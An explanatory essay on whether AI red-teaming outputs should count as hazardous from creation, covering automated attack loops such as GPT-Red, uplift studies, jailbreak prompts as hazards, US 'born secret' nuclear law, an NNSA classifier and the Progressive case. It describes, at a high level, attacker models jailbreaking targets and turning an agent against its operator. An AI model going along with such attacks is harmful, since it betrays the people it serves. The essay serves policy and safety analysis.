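# Should AI-generated threat scenarios be treated as hazardous from the moment of creation?

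## What automated red-teaming produces, and when a rule could apply to it

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system on purpose to learn what harm it could do in the wrong hands. Human security teams used to do most of this work. Developers now give a growing share of it to automated red-teaming, in which software, usually another AI model, writes the attacks and scores the results.

A successful red-teaming test can create the hazardous material it tests for. If testers want to know whether a model will write a usable plan for an attack, the clearest proof is such a plan, which is then stored on somebody's server. Investigators for the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive, as Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported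 in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). A rule could restrict material like this from the moment it exists, only after a reviewer has looked at it, or only when somebody wants to publish it.

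### The loop and the files it leaves

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of red-teaming. In manual red-teaming, people write the prompts and judge the answers. In automated red-teaming, AI models or templates generate the prompts, and classifiers sometimes grade the answers. Mixed methods start with prompts written by people and use software to generate more from them.

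Automated red-teaming runs as a loop, which *AdversaBench* (2026) demonstrates on tasks harmless enough that nothing needs hiding. The experimenters wrote 45 starting prompts, or seeds, each with a note of the expected behavior and a reference answer. An attacker model alters a seed, and the model under test, called the target, answers it. Three judge models vote pass or fail, and a fourth model settles any disagreement. In one run, the seed limited the length of the answer, but the target wrote several paragraphs. Two judges failed the answer, one passed it, and the fourth model ruled it a failure.

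If the test uses a question about pathogens instead of the length limit, the process is the same, but each step leaves material on disk that a stranger might want.

The first files exist before any attack, because the software needs a goal and a scoring standard. In tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by how close it comes to a maximally harmful one. Anyone who writes such a standard must at least outline what a very harmful answer would contain. The same graders reject attempts that already include the forbidden content, since the answer would then tell the user nothing materially new. This is sensible test design, but it also means that the red-teaming loop selects for answers that give the user new information.

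The attempt and the response come next, and any plan or design would appear in the response. The grader then adds a score, sometimes with reasons, and the scores turn the collected text into a ranked list.

In the last step, the results guide the next round. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, an attacker model OpenAI built for internal use, discards failed attempts and develops the successful ones further. Other systems also use failures, so it shouldn't be assumed that a loop discards them. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), the judge gives feedback on an unsuccessful attack so that the attacker can improve it. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains its evaluator model on a stock of prompts, the responses to them, and labels decided by a panel's majority vote.

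OpenAI's GPT-Red looks mainly for ways to turn an AI agent against the person it works for, though its training also covered conversations meant to draw out forbidden help. It saves each candidate attack as a file, tries it on the target, and edits the file in response to the target's behavior and the judges' feedback until it judges the attack good enough or runs out of time. The training procedure discards the intermediate exchanges, but the finished attacks are reused. Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of them against other GPT models and found that they worked far more often on the older ones. When preparing GPT-5.6, the team ranked attacks by success rate, trained the new model on the weaker half, and held back the stronger half to test it. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the most potent attacks.

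The run also produces the attacker model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its attacker model, GPT-Red, found working attacks in 84 percent of the scenarios in a replica of an earlier red-teaming contest, compared with 13 percent for human testers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys to keep these skills away from adversaries. The model would retain them even if OpenAI deleted every log from its runs.

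### Information hazard and uplift

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Most later writers on the subject start from this definition.

Bostrom's definition includes information that could spread, so a file that nobody has shared can already count. But the information also has to be true, and a language model's plan may be confidently stated but false. Often nobody knows at the moment of creation whether a plan would work, and with weapons nobody can safely find out by trying. Someone could therefore believe that some outputs are hazardous from creation and still doubt that anyone could identify them that early. Bostrom was cataloguing harms and expressly left policy aside, so the definition does not settle when a restriction should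 start.

Being true is not enough to make an output hazardous either. The hazard depends on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that someone gains from the output beyond what they could already find or do. Uplift depends on the reader as much as on the text, since a weapons chemist may learn nothing from a page that greatly helps a chemistry student.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reported one of the largest attempts to measure this. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights asked people with little relevant training to plan attacks on paper, which gave them 527 usable "red teams". One group had only ordinary internet search. Another had an unreleased AI model from the start. A third planned without the model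 on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The researchers called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant and came to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

Only the radiological domain passed, yet the experts rated 69 percent of the model-assisted work they sampled in the chemical domain expert-level, practically the same share as in the radiological domain. An answer can read like a specialist's and still help its reader only about as much as a search engine would have, which complicates any scheme that sorts outputs by how expert they look.

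The model may still have helped despite falling short of the threshold, since revised chemical plans improved on the operational side by nearly enough to count. The study was also built to judge a model, so it compared group averages. One excellent plan in a mediocre batch would barely move the average, but a rule about outputs has to deal with single files.

The exercise produced 6,829 conversations with the model, made up of 27,766 prompts and responses. People conducted all of them in sittings of four to six hours, with no software attacker. Software does not need such sittings. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used 36,220 inputs for training and another 30,400 for testing, each asking an attacker model for attacks toward a stated goal. A second model wrote the inputs from only a description of the goal.

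The dangerous material was also useful. Gupta and colleagues report that the developers trained the model against the weaknesses the study had exposed, and that it no longer crossed the thresholds when retested.

### Six kinds of output

Red-team outputs differ in where their danger comes from. The mildest is the bare premise, such as "a dismissed employee sabotages a water plant". Bostrom recognizes an idea hazard, in which a general idea creates risk without any detailed specification, and notes that merely showing something to be possible can help others repeat it. But thrillers are full of such premises, and few of the ones testers type in would be new to anyone.

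Restating public facts should provide close to zero uplift, since a search would turn up the same information. The exception is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of options, and pointing out the most promising few saves them a long search, even if all of those few are already published. A red-teaming log routinely identifies such options because a grader has sorted its entries by harmfulness.

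Compilations are harder to judge because they join facts that are individually public into a whole that reveals more than its parts. Gupta and colleagues have a similar central worry, that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgment a novice needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. A reviewer who checks a compilation line by line may find that each line is already public and approve the whole document.

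A new design contains information that no public source does. It is the clearest case of Bostrom's data hazard, where specific data such as a blueprint creates the risk, and the only kind of text on this list that might teach an expert something about weapons. Whether the text is true also matters most here, because an untested design may not work.

Automated red-teaming can often confirm immediately that an attack on a real system works, which removes most of the doubt about whether the flaw is real. Somebody can usually repair such a flaw, unlike a fact about chemistry. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. Among other things, GPT-Red got an expensive item marked down to 50 cents, and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses so that new safeguards could follow. How much a developer publishes about a flaw depends on which systems it affects. Anthropic's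 *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two attacks that affected no system in production. By contrast, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company will publish the methods behind the December findings.

Finally, red-teaming produces the prompts that elicited these outputs. A prompt may contain no dangerous facts, but people can use it to get the dangerous answer again from any model on which it works. Ahmad and colleagues give this as their example of how red-teaming creates information hazards, because exposing a little-known way around a model's safeguards can speed up misuse. Destroying a plan protects very little if the prompt stays in a shared folder. However, prompts can become less effective on newer models. One class of attack that had worked more than 95 percent of the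 time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model that OpenAI had trained against it. The older model remains just as vulnerable wherever people can still use it.

These kinds usually occur together. OpenAI's human testers typically record the prompt and response, the category, the level of risk and how they chose that level. One record can therefore contain a compilation, the prompt for producing it again and an expert's opinion that the risk is serious.

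### Where a rule can begin

A restriction on an output can take effect when a system creates it, when someone reviews it, when its holder shares it with another person or organization, or when someone publishes it.

Private contracts already use the first point. OpenAI pays outside testers who can defeat its safeguards on a set of biology questions. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) places all prompts, completions, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Testers must keep every answer secret, whether dull or alarming, and nobody has to read it first. OpenAI (2026) has since made the program a standing private one, on similar terms. By contrast, Chen and colleagues released their platform openly. Their benchmark has 3,876 red-teaming tasks. Software optimized the attacks, and people then reviewed them for quality and practicality, which for an attack includes whether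 it is realistic.

The four points would occur in order for a report written in an office, but not in an automated loop. The response goes to a grader model within moments, and a good attack may be used to train the next model, all of which can happen before any person has read a word. To be workable, a rule that requires review before sharing must define sharing. If sharing includes passing an output to another program, the rule stops the loop. If it includes only human access, the loop continues, and the restricted material may shape a model that millions of people then use.

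It also has to answer three questions: what triggers it, who decides, and who bears the duty. US nuclear law, for instance, takes subject matter as the trigger for its category of Restricted Data and needs no official to decide anything. The main positions on AI outputs answer like this:

| Position | What triggers the restriction | Who decides | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict everything at creation | The output exists | Nobody, case by case; the rule applies by itself | Whoever generates or holds the output |
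| Hold everything provisionally, then sort | The output exists, but the hold ends with a decision | A reviewer, who releases it or keeps it restricted | The developer at first, then the holders of whatever stays restricted |
| Restrict only what a reviewer marks | The reviewer's mark | The reviewer | Holders who know of the mark |
| Restrict only publication | A plan to publish | The developer, an editor, an agency or a court | The would-be publisher |

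The argument for restricting every output at creation is that nobody can recall a leaked file, and that people understand an output least in its first hours. But the rule would also cover thriller premises and textbook facts, and it would impose a duty on people who may not know what their software wrote overnight.

A provisional hold covers the same early hours but is meant to release harmless material after review. How well this works depends on how fast reviewers can read and how often they make mistakes. If material arrives faster than they can review it, the hold becomes an unintended permanent restriction.

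Those who would restrict only the outputs a reviewer marks as hazardous put more weight on the work that red-team outputs make possible, such as repairing models and comparing results between laboratories. They accept that outputs will be unrestricted until they are reviewed, and they rely on the reviewer to notice when a compilation of entirely public information is hazardous.

Restricting only publication leaves the most room for research and requires anyone who wants to silence a speaker to justify it. But it lets developers decide how to store the scenarios and who can access them internally, and it would not stop a thief or a disloyal employee from releasing them.

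## How US nuclear law classifies information at creation

Since 1946 the United States has had a law, the Atomic Energy Act, that can make information secret as soon as someone creates it. On the government's reading, a physicist who privately works out a bomb design has created secret information, even if no official knows it exists. Lawyers call such information "born classified" or "born secret", and the Act's term is "Restricted Data".

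### The definition

The version now in force dates from 1954. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* finds only slight differences from the 1946 definition. Congress added the word "design" and relaxed the test for release. Before 1954, officials could declassify data only if publication would not adversely affect the nation's defense and security. Since then, the test has been whether publication would pose an "undue risk", which leaves more room for judgment.

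Much of what follows comes from the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which includes a history by Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, and an article by the law professor Mary Cheh. Cheh showed that the definition could cover a college physics discussion or daily news reports on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, because the Act counts research data as part of "design" and theoretical analysis as research.

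The definition doesn't mention where the data came from, who owns it or whether it has already been published. It doesn't mention accuracy either, so a bomb design that would never work is still, on a plain reading, data concerning the design of atomic weapons. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, by contrast, covers only true information. The difference matters for language models because what they write can be false.

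In practice, officials have narrowed the category by releasing whole subjects at a time. The general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the system until 1975, told Congress in 1956 that new information in a released subject was not born classified. But under a 1998 regulation that Quist describes, the Department of Energy can restrict new information in a released subject if that information has not spread widely in public.

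Under ordinary classification rules, which the president sets by executive order, a document is unclassified unless an authorized official decides that it fits a listed category and that disclosing it would do damage. The Atomic Energy Act has the opposite default, so the information it covers stays secret unless an official declassifies it.

Cheh expected this default to produce too much secrecy, because an official can revisit a mistaken decision to withhold information but cannot take back a mistaken release. The volume of material makes the problem worse. When the Commission took over from the Army in January 1947, it inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, all secret until reviewed, and it took more than a year to release any substantial amount.

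### What the law forbids

Creating Restricted Data is not a crime. Department of Energy officials also told the House Committee on Government Operations that no statute prohibits merely possessing it. Quist is less sure, and suggests that an author without a security clearance might lose the right to keep his own data. Cheh's analysis supports the officials' view, since she concluded that the Act's clearance rules do not apply to privately developed information.

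The U.S. Code sets out two offences for communicating Restricted Data. Someone who passes the data to any other person with intent to injure the United States, or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation, can go to prison for life. The lesser offence requires only "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways. FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data* gives the maximum penalty for it as ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

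A separate provision of the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, applies to present and former officials, members of the armed forces, government contractors and licensees. It does not require harm. Such a person violates it by knowingly passing on the data, with reason to believe that it is Restricted Data, to somebody who has no authority to receive it. The provision matters to AI companies because some of them work with the government. OpenAI already had agreements with the Treasury Department and NASA in 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The provision covers "any Restricted Data", with no stated limit to data that came through the contract, so a developer might fall under this stricter rule without ever receiving a nuclear secret from the government. Cheh's argument about clearance rules would be the developer's best defense.

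The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law, as the government did in 1979 to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

For a private developer, the information is secret from creation, but the legal duty mostly begins when someone communicates it. Suppose an automated red-teaming run writes a credible weapon design. An attacker model that passes the design to a grader model has not obviously communicated it to any "individual or person", so the run can probably continue, and the company can probably keep the file. The legal risk starts when an engineer sends the design to somebody else. Even then, the main offence requires some reason to expect that the design will be used against the United States or for another country's benefit.

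### Where the "born classified" reading came from

In April 1940, American physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing work on nuclear fission that might help Germany. Their silence was itself a clue for a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, who noticed in early 1942 that the leading names had disappeared from American and British journals and wrote to Stalin to urge a bomb project. The US Army took over the American work that year and treated everything about it as secret, including its existence. Hewlett traced the "born classified" idea to Congress carrying this wartime practice into peacetime law.

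Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have restricted technical know-how but not basic science. His committee found the two too hard to separate, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 made it less inclined to try, so it settled on one broad category, Restricted Data. The government already held this information and kept it secret, so the definition mostly described existing practice.

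It is unclear whether Congress also meant to cover a private person's own ideas. The Secretary of War had warned McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop private people from passing on military information they had discovered themselves, so the senators had at least heard of the gap. In 1947 the Attorney General saw "considerable indication" that they had meant to close it, but he suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt. The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which did not act on it.

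For the next decade the Commission avoided the problem by allowing companies to work with Restricted Data only under contracts or access agreements. Then several firms became interested in gas centrifuges, which might enrich uranium cheaply in small plants that are easy to hide. A firm that did its own research and never asked for government data would not have signed a contract or access agreement. In 1964 the Commission's staff drafted a regulation, Part 26, that explicitly relied on the claim that the Act covered data produced by people who had never taken part in government nuclear work.

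Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, doubted that Congress had given the Atomic Energy Commission control over private information. He reasoned that Congress would have stated such a drastic step explicitly. Of the sections the Commission relied on, one only stated a policy, others assumed that a contract or license existed, and the criminal provisions dealt with treasonable conduct and conspiracy. The Commission's own expert, Franklin Parks, conceded that these points had "substantial merit". But he replied that Congress in 1946 had been determined to protect the secret of the bomb, and that the sections made sense only when read together with that aim in mind. The Justice Department eventually accepted the regulation on condition that the Commission remove its references to criminal penalties, which suggests limited confidence in the legal basis for the regulation.

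When the Commission asked for public comment in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights. It thought Congress had never clearly considered private data, because private research with possible military significance began only after the 1954 Act. This seems the best explanation for why the record doesn't address the issue. The Secretary of War's warning is weak evidence against this explanation, since he was describing a gap in a different statute.

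The commissioners were still unconvinced by another draft of the regulation in January 1969, and they never issued it. When a Michigan company began research on laser fusion that had possible uses in weapon design, the Commission returned to an earlier method instead of relying on the secrecy law alone. It signed a contract that paid the company nothing but gave the government a legal basis for secrecy.

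### How private authors have fared

Most private authors have complied with officials' requests, so the government has rarely had to defend its reading of the Act. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. The article's author, Hans Bethe, advised the Commission, so he was not fully independent of it. In the 1960s four companies stopped their centrifuge research when the Commission asked.

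The best-known independent author is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, but they do not identify the order or the official. Quist does not mention Phillips when describing disputes over private data, and Representative Paul McCloskey does not include him among the nine authors named in his comments on the House report, though neither list is presented as complete. Under the “born classified” reading of the law, no order would have been necessary, and Zhang and Henderson may mean by “classified” only that officials treated the paper as Restricted Data.

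In a better-documented case, the Secretary of Energy declared in June 2001 that parts of a private process for enriching uranium with lasers were Restricted Data. SILEX Systems, an Australian company, had developed the process, and the American firm USEC had acquired it. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported that this was the first time in over twenty years that the government had used the Act to classify information from outside government. An official called the classification process "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision, so this case, too, produced no ruling on whether the government can control private ideas this way.

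After public interest groups objected to the idea of privately generated Restricted Data, the Department of Energy adopted a rule in 1998 that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary could classify such information, in writing and with a public notice. Current federal regulations (eCFR) still assign the decision to those two officials and forbid them to delegate it.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear information is secret from creation. If the Act already makes a private design secret, the Secretary's signature only confirms that status. But if the signature makes the design secret, private data is unclassified until an official acts, like almost all other information. Quist noticed a similar problem elsewhere in the 1998 rules, which imply that officials can decide to classify nuclear information, although the Act gives them power only to declassify it. A developer could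 argue that an output without a signature is not yet Restricted Data. The government could answer that a regulation cannot narrow a definition that Congress wrote. Operators of automated systems would find the developer's reading much easier to comply with, since the Secretary of Energy will not sign thousands of log entries and unsigned entries would not be Restricted Data.

### Outputs and open weights

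Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may well apply to AI. A model's answer that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may communicate Restricted Data. Showing that the model had only combined public sources would be no defense, because in the 1979 case the government said the danger came from how an article brought certain concepts together for the first time. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs.

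Their claim about the status of outputs is strong, at least if the Act covers private data. The phrase "all data" leaves no obvious room for a software exception, and language models are good at producing compilations. Their claim that there is a "high chance" of liability is weaker, because liability depends on what somebody knew or intended.

A model has no legal intent, so a prosecutor would have to look at the developer's intent. Zhang and Henderson say this might be easy to prove, for two reasons. First, by their account, once the government had shown that the information could be injurious, the judge in 1979 assumed that the publisher had reason to believe it would cause harm. Second, developers have warned about this risk themselves. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it believed models were substantially closer to posing real dangers in areas including nuclear weapons.

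But someone who has received a general warning about future models does not thereby know about one unopened file among thousands. The magazine's editors knew what was in their article, and the Department of Energy had told them it objected. The statute also requires reason to believe that "such data" will be used to cause injury or to benefit a foreign nation, which seems to refer to particular information and a likely use.

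Lawyers in 1980 disagreed about how hard this standard was to meet. Cheh thought it was easy, because courts had read almost identical words in the Espionage Act to cover any help to a foreign country, even help that did the United States no harm. McCloskey, a former prosecutor, believed that a private author would almost never be convicted, since twelve jurors would have to agree beyond a reasonable doubt on the author's state of mind. Both could be right, because the words are broad but a jury might still refuse to apply them to a researcher who was trying to make a model safer.

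An injunction requires no jury, so it is probably a more realistic danger for a developer than a criminal conviction. The threat of prosecution may also be enough to deter a developer. When McCloskey suggested at a hearing that the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself, the Department of Energy's deputy general counsel replied that this "may very well be true".

The knowledge requirement can also expose developers to more legal risk if they red-team their models. A developer who tests carefully for nuclear weapons knowledge, and keeps an expert's note that a particular design looks sound, has created evidence against itself if the design later gets out, while one who never tests has little reason to believe that any given answer is dangerous. Zhang and Henderson's use of Anthropic's warning would likewise make candor about risk a legal liability. A rule for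 AI outputs would need some protection for people who test in good faith, but the Act's main offence has none beyond its state-of-mind requirement.

When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can have a copy. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if the weights contain nuclear information that the public can retrieve, the weights themselves, or at least the part that holds the information, may be born secret. If a company keeps the weights to itself and filters the model's answers, perhaps only the outputs are secret.

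The text of the Act gives the first half of this some support. The U.S. Code covers any document, plan, "model" or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". Congress had physical models in mind, but "incorporating" could also describe weights. The second half fits less well, because Restricted Data is defined by subject matter, and neither a filter nor release changes what the weights contain. The difference between open and closed models makes more sense as a matter of communication, since publishing the weights discloses any secret they contain, while a filtered service is designed to withhold it.

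The Act also covers only nuclear subjects. The plans for attacking an electrical grid that federal investigators obtained from AI platforms are not Restricted Data, however usable they might be. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restrictions on information are the right tool once ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest focusing more on later steps. There is a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which tried to control the materials for a bomb. The House Committee on Government Operations took the treaty as a concession that atomic know-how was already, for practical purposes, public. Controlling materials works for nuclear weapons because nobody can build one without plutonium or enriched uranium, but there is no similar bottleneck for exploiting a software flaw.

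### Authors who cannot find out

To obey the law, a developer has to know which of its outputs are Restricted Data, and people without a clearance have long found this difficult. Enrico Fermi told Congress in 1949 that he had avoided atomic energy in his nuclear physics course, partly because a student's question might force him to admit that the answer was secret. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, testified in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what was classified. When Cheh looked for a list of released subjects in 1979, the only one available was more than six years old, and the Department of Energy acknowledged that it was obsolete.

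Asking an expert does not help much. In 1980, the Department's security rules forbade government weapons experts to publicly confirm or deny the accuracy of any article on weapon design, and the current regulation in the eCFR still contains a "no comment" policy. This is sensible because an official's answer can be more sensitive than the text itself. If an official tells an author that the third paragraph is secret, the author learns that it is probably right.

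In April 1979 four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn asking for an investigation into the government's release of classified information in court papers. The Department of Energy classified their letter and kept it classified until the day before a congressional hearing in March 1980, although national publications had already printed the whole text.

Private authors generally don't have to submit their writing for review, but anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material must either apply for a patent or send the Department of Energy a complete description within six months. Either way, the Department can decide that the invention contains Restricted Data. If an AI system came up with a new enrichment method, its developer might have to report it, though the rule is written for human inventors.

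Automated red-teaming makes the problem worse, because it requires a grader that can judge whether a dangerous answer is correct. A company without access to classified information cannot build a reliable grader for weapon designs. If people with clearances built one, its scores would reveal which designs were sound, and those scores could be more dangerous than the designs alone.

### Testing where the secrets already are

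Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency with the relevant weapons expertise, found a way around some of this. In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and they later moved on to its successor. They worked in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios.

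This lets the people who hold the secrets test the model without having to share those secrets with the company. Cleared testers can tell whether an answer is right, and a dangerous answer first appears in a place meant for such material. Anthropic did not disclose what the tests found.

Anthropic still had to protect the public version of Claude without learning the facts it was supposed to guard. According to Anthropic, after a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

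The NNSA and Anthropic then had to test the classifier. The NNSA could not share its classified material as a test set, and Anthropic did not want to expose its users' conversations, so Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. The classifier was about 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic has since used it to monitor a share of Claude's traffic.

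The NNSA therefore told the company which conversations were worrying without explaining the physics behind its judgment. The list must still reveal something about the agency's concerns, which is presumably why the agency chose its contents so carefully.

The classifier cannot tell a developer whether a given output is legally Restricted Data. It may also miss a new design, because it relies on signs that experts already knew to look for. And it depends on an agency that holds the relevant secrets and is willing to spend a year on one company's models. Anthropic has said it will share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Zhang and Henderson think private conversations with the government might serve a handful of large laboratories, but that smaller ones will need a clear public process as their models become more capable. Developers who release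 their weights have no traffic to monitor when people run the models on their own computers.

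## The Progressive case and court orders against publication

Most private authors did what nuclear officials asked, so their cases never reached a judge. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, refused, and in March 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop it from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order lasted six months. Lawyers call such an order a prior restraint because it forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts very rarely grant one, since the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press.

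### How Morland assembled the article

The fullest account of the case is *Born Secret* by DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981), four physicists who reviewed the article in draft and later gave sworn statements for the magazine's side. They wrote from the defence's perspective, but thought the article could have made its point with much less detail.

The magazine's editors believed that secrecy about nuclear weapons stifled public debate but kept little from foreign governments. In 1978 they asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to investigate. He had served in the air force and worked as a commercial pilot, and had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading encyclopedias and the Congressional Record, touring weapons plants by arrangement with the Department of Energy, and interviewing people who knew more about the subject. He drew diagrams and kept asking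 whether they were accurate, which he later called "a process of elimination".

He wanted to prove that the most famous secret in the country was not really secret, and the obvious proof was to print it.

In February 1979 the magazine sent drafts to outside reviewers. One reviewer, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens urged the editors not to publish, and when they refused he sent the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors then submitted a copy themselves and asked the Department to check its accuracy.

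According to the judge, Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the editors' copy reached the Department on February 27. On March 1 the Department's general counsel called to say that the article contained Restricted Data, and the next day an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret passages, which made up about a fifth of the text. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued the next day.

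In a December 1979 column, *H-bomb secrets and prior restraint*, Littlewood called it a mistake to submit the article at all. The government's complaint supports him, because its first count alleged that the Department's warnings had given the editors "reason to believe" that publication would harm the United States, which is the state of mind the Atomic Energy Act requires. A developer who asks officials about a particular output could create the same evidence against itself.

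### Why the judge stopped it

Warren issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency measure, on March 9. At the hearing he said he would want to think hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. On March 26 he considered a preliminary injunction, which would last until the case was decided. To get one, the government had to show only that it was reasonably likely to win the case and would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.

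He first proposed that a panel of two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives and a respected lawyer or retired judge try to negotiate the deletions within ten days. The parties had until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. When they did not, he issued the injunction.

Warren's statutory ground was the Atomic Energy Act, which bans communicating Restricted Data but does not mention publishing. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, argued that this omission was decisive. Goodale was an executive of the New York Times Company, so he had an interest in the answer, but his argument was respectable. The Espionage Act, whose wording is very similar, uses "publish" in some sections and only "communicate" in others, and a judge had held in 1971 that "communicate" did not include "publish". Warren addressed the point in one sentence, saying he was convinced that the Atomic Energy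 Act's terms include publishing in a magazine.

The constitutional question was harder. In the Pentagon Papers case, the U.S. Supreme Court (1971) had refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court's very short joint opinion held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden". The test that later lawyers use comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White. Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". The government had proposed a looser standard of "grave and irreparable" danger. In the *Progressive* case, Warren combined the two into "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm" and held that the government had met that standard.

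Warren's own account of the evidence makes that doubtful, because the harm he described was grave but neither certain nor immediate. He accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement and that a country would need large industrial resources and many skilled people. He wrote that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation move faster by steering it away from dead ends. In 1971 Justice William Brennan had objected to this kind of claim, that publication "could", "might" or "may" do damage. Warren did formally find that publication "will" cause direct and immediate damage, but the damage was an acceleration of other countries' weapons programs, which would take years. Elsewhere he required only a "likelihood" of injury, and newspapers supporting the appeal complained that he had misquoted Stewart.

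He could reply in two ways. First, even the strictest precedents allowed the government to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, and he thought technical information about the hydrogen bomb was the modern equivalent, since a nuclear war could begin without warning. Second, he could point to the Act, whereas the government had relied on no statute in the Pentagon Papers case, as White had stressed. But Stewart had added that if Congress did authorize suits to block publication, courts would still have to decide whether the law was constitutional.

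Warren seems to have been moved most by what he called the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct the error. A mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct.

The case for restricting AI outputs at creation relies on the same asymmetry and has the same weakness. Warren compared a certain loss with the worst imaginable one and never estimated how likely the second was. By that reasoning, a sufficiently terrible scenario would justify any restraint, however little the article contributed to it. The argument needs a probability threshold, which Stewart's "surely" provided.

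The government conceded that some of the information was public, so it also relied on the compilation argument, that bringing the concepts together created the danger. Warren found that some concepts were not public, so he did not rest the injunction on compilation alone. He added that even where the facts were public, the author needed skill to recognize which ones mattered, ask the right questions and guess correctly. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

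### The defence and the library shelves

The magazine answered that republishing public information could not further injure the country. Its lawyers quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had written in an espionage case that condensing and rearranging information already available to a foreign government gives that government no forbidden advantage.

*The Progressive*'s experts tried to show that the information was publicly available. Theodore Postol, one of the four physicists who co-wrote *Born Secret*, swore that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions within hours of seeing a diagram in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. Edward Teller, who had led the push for the hydrogen bomb, had supplied the diagram. Seven other physicists backed Postol in nearly identical statements. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the government's Livermore laboratory, carried more weight because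 he had designed such weapons. He called parts of the government's main technical statement misleading and wrong.

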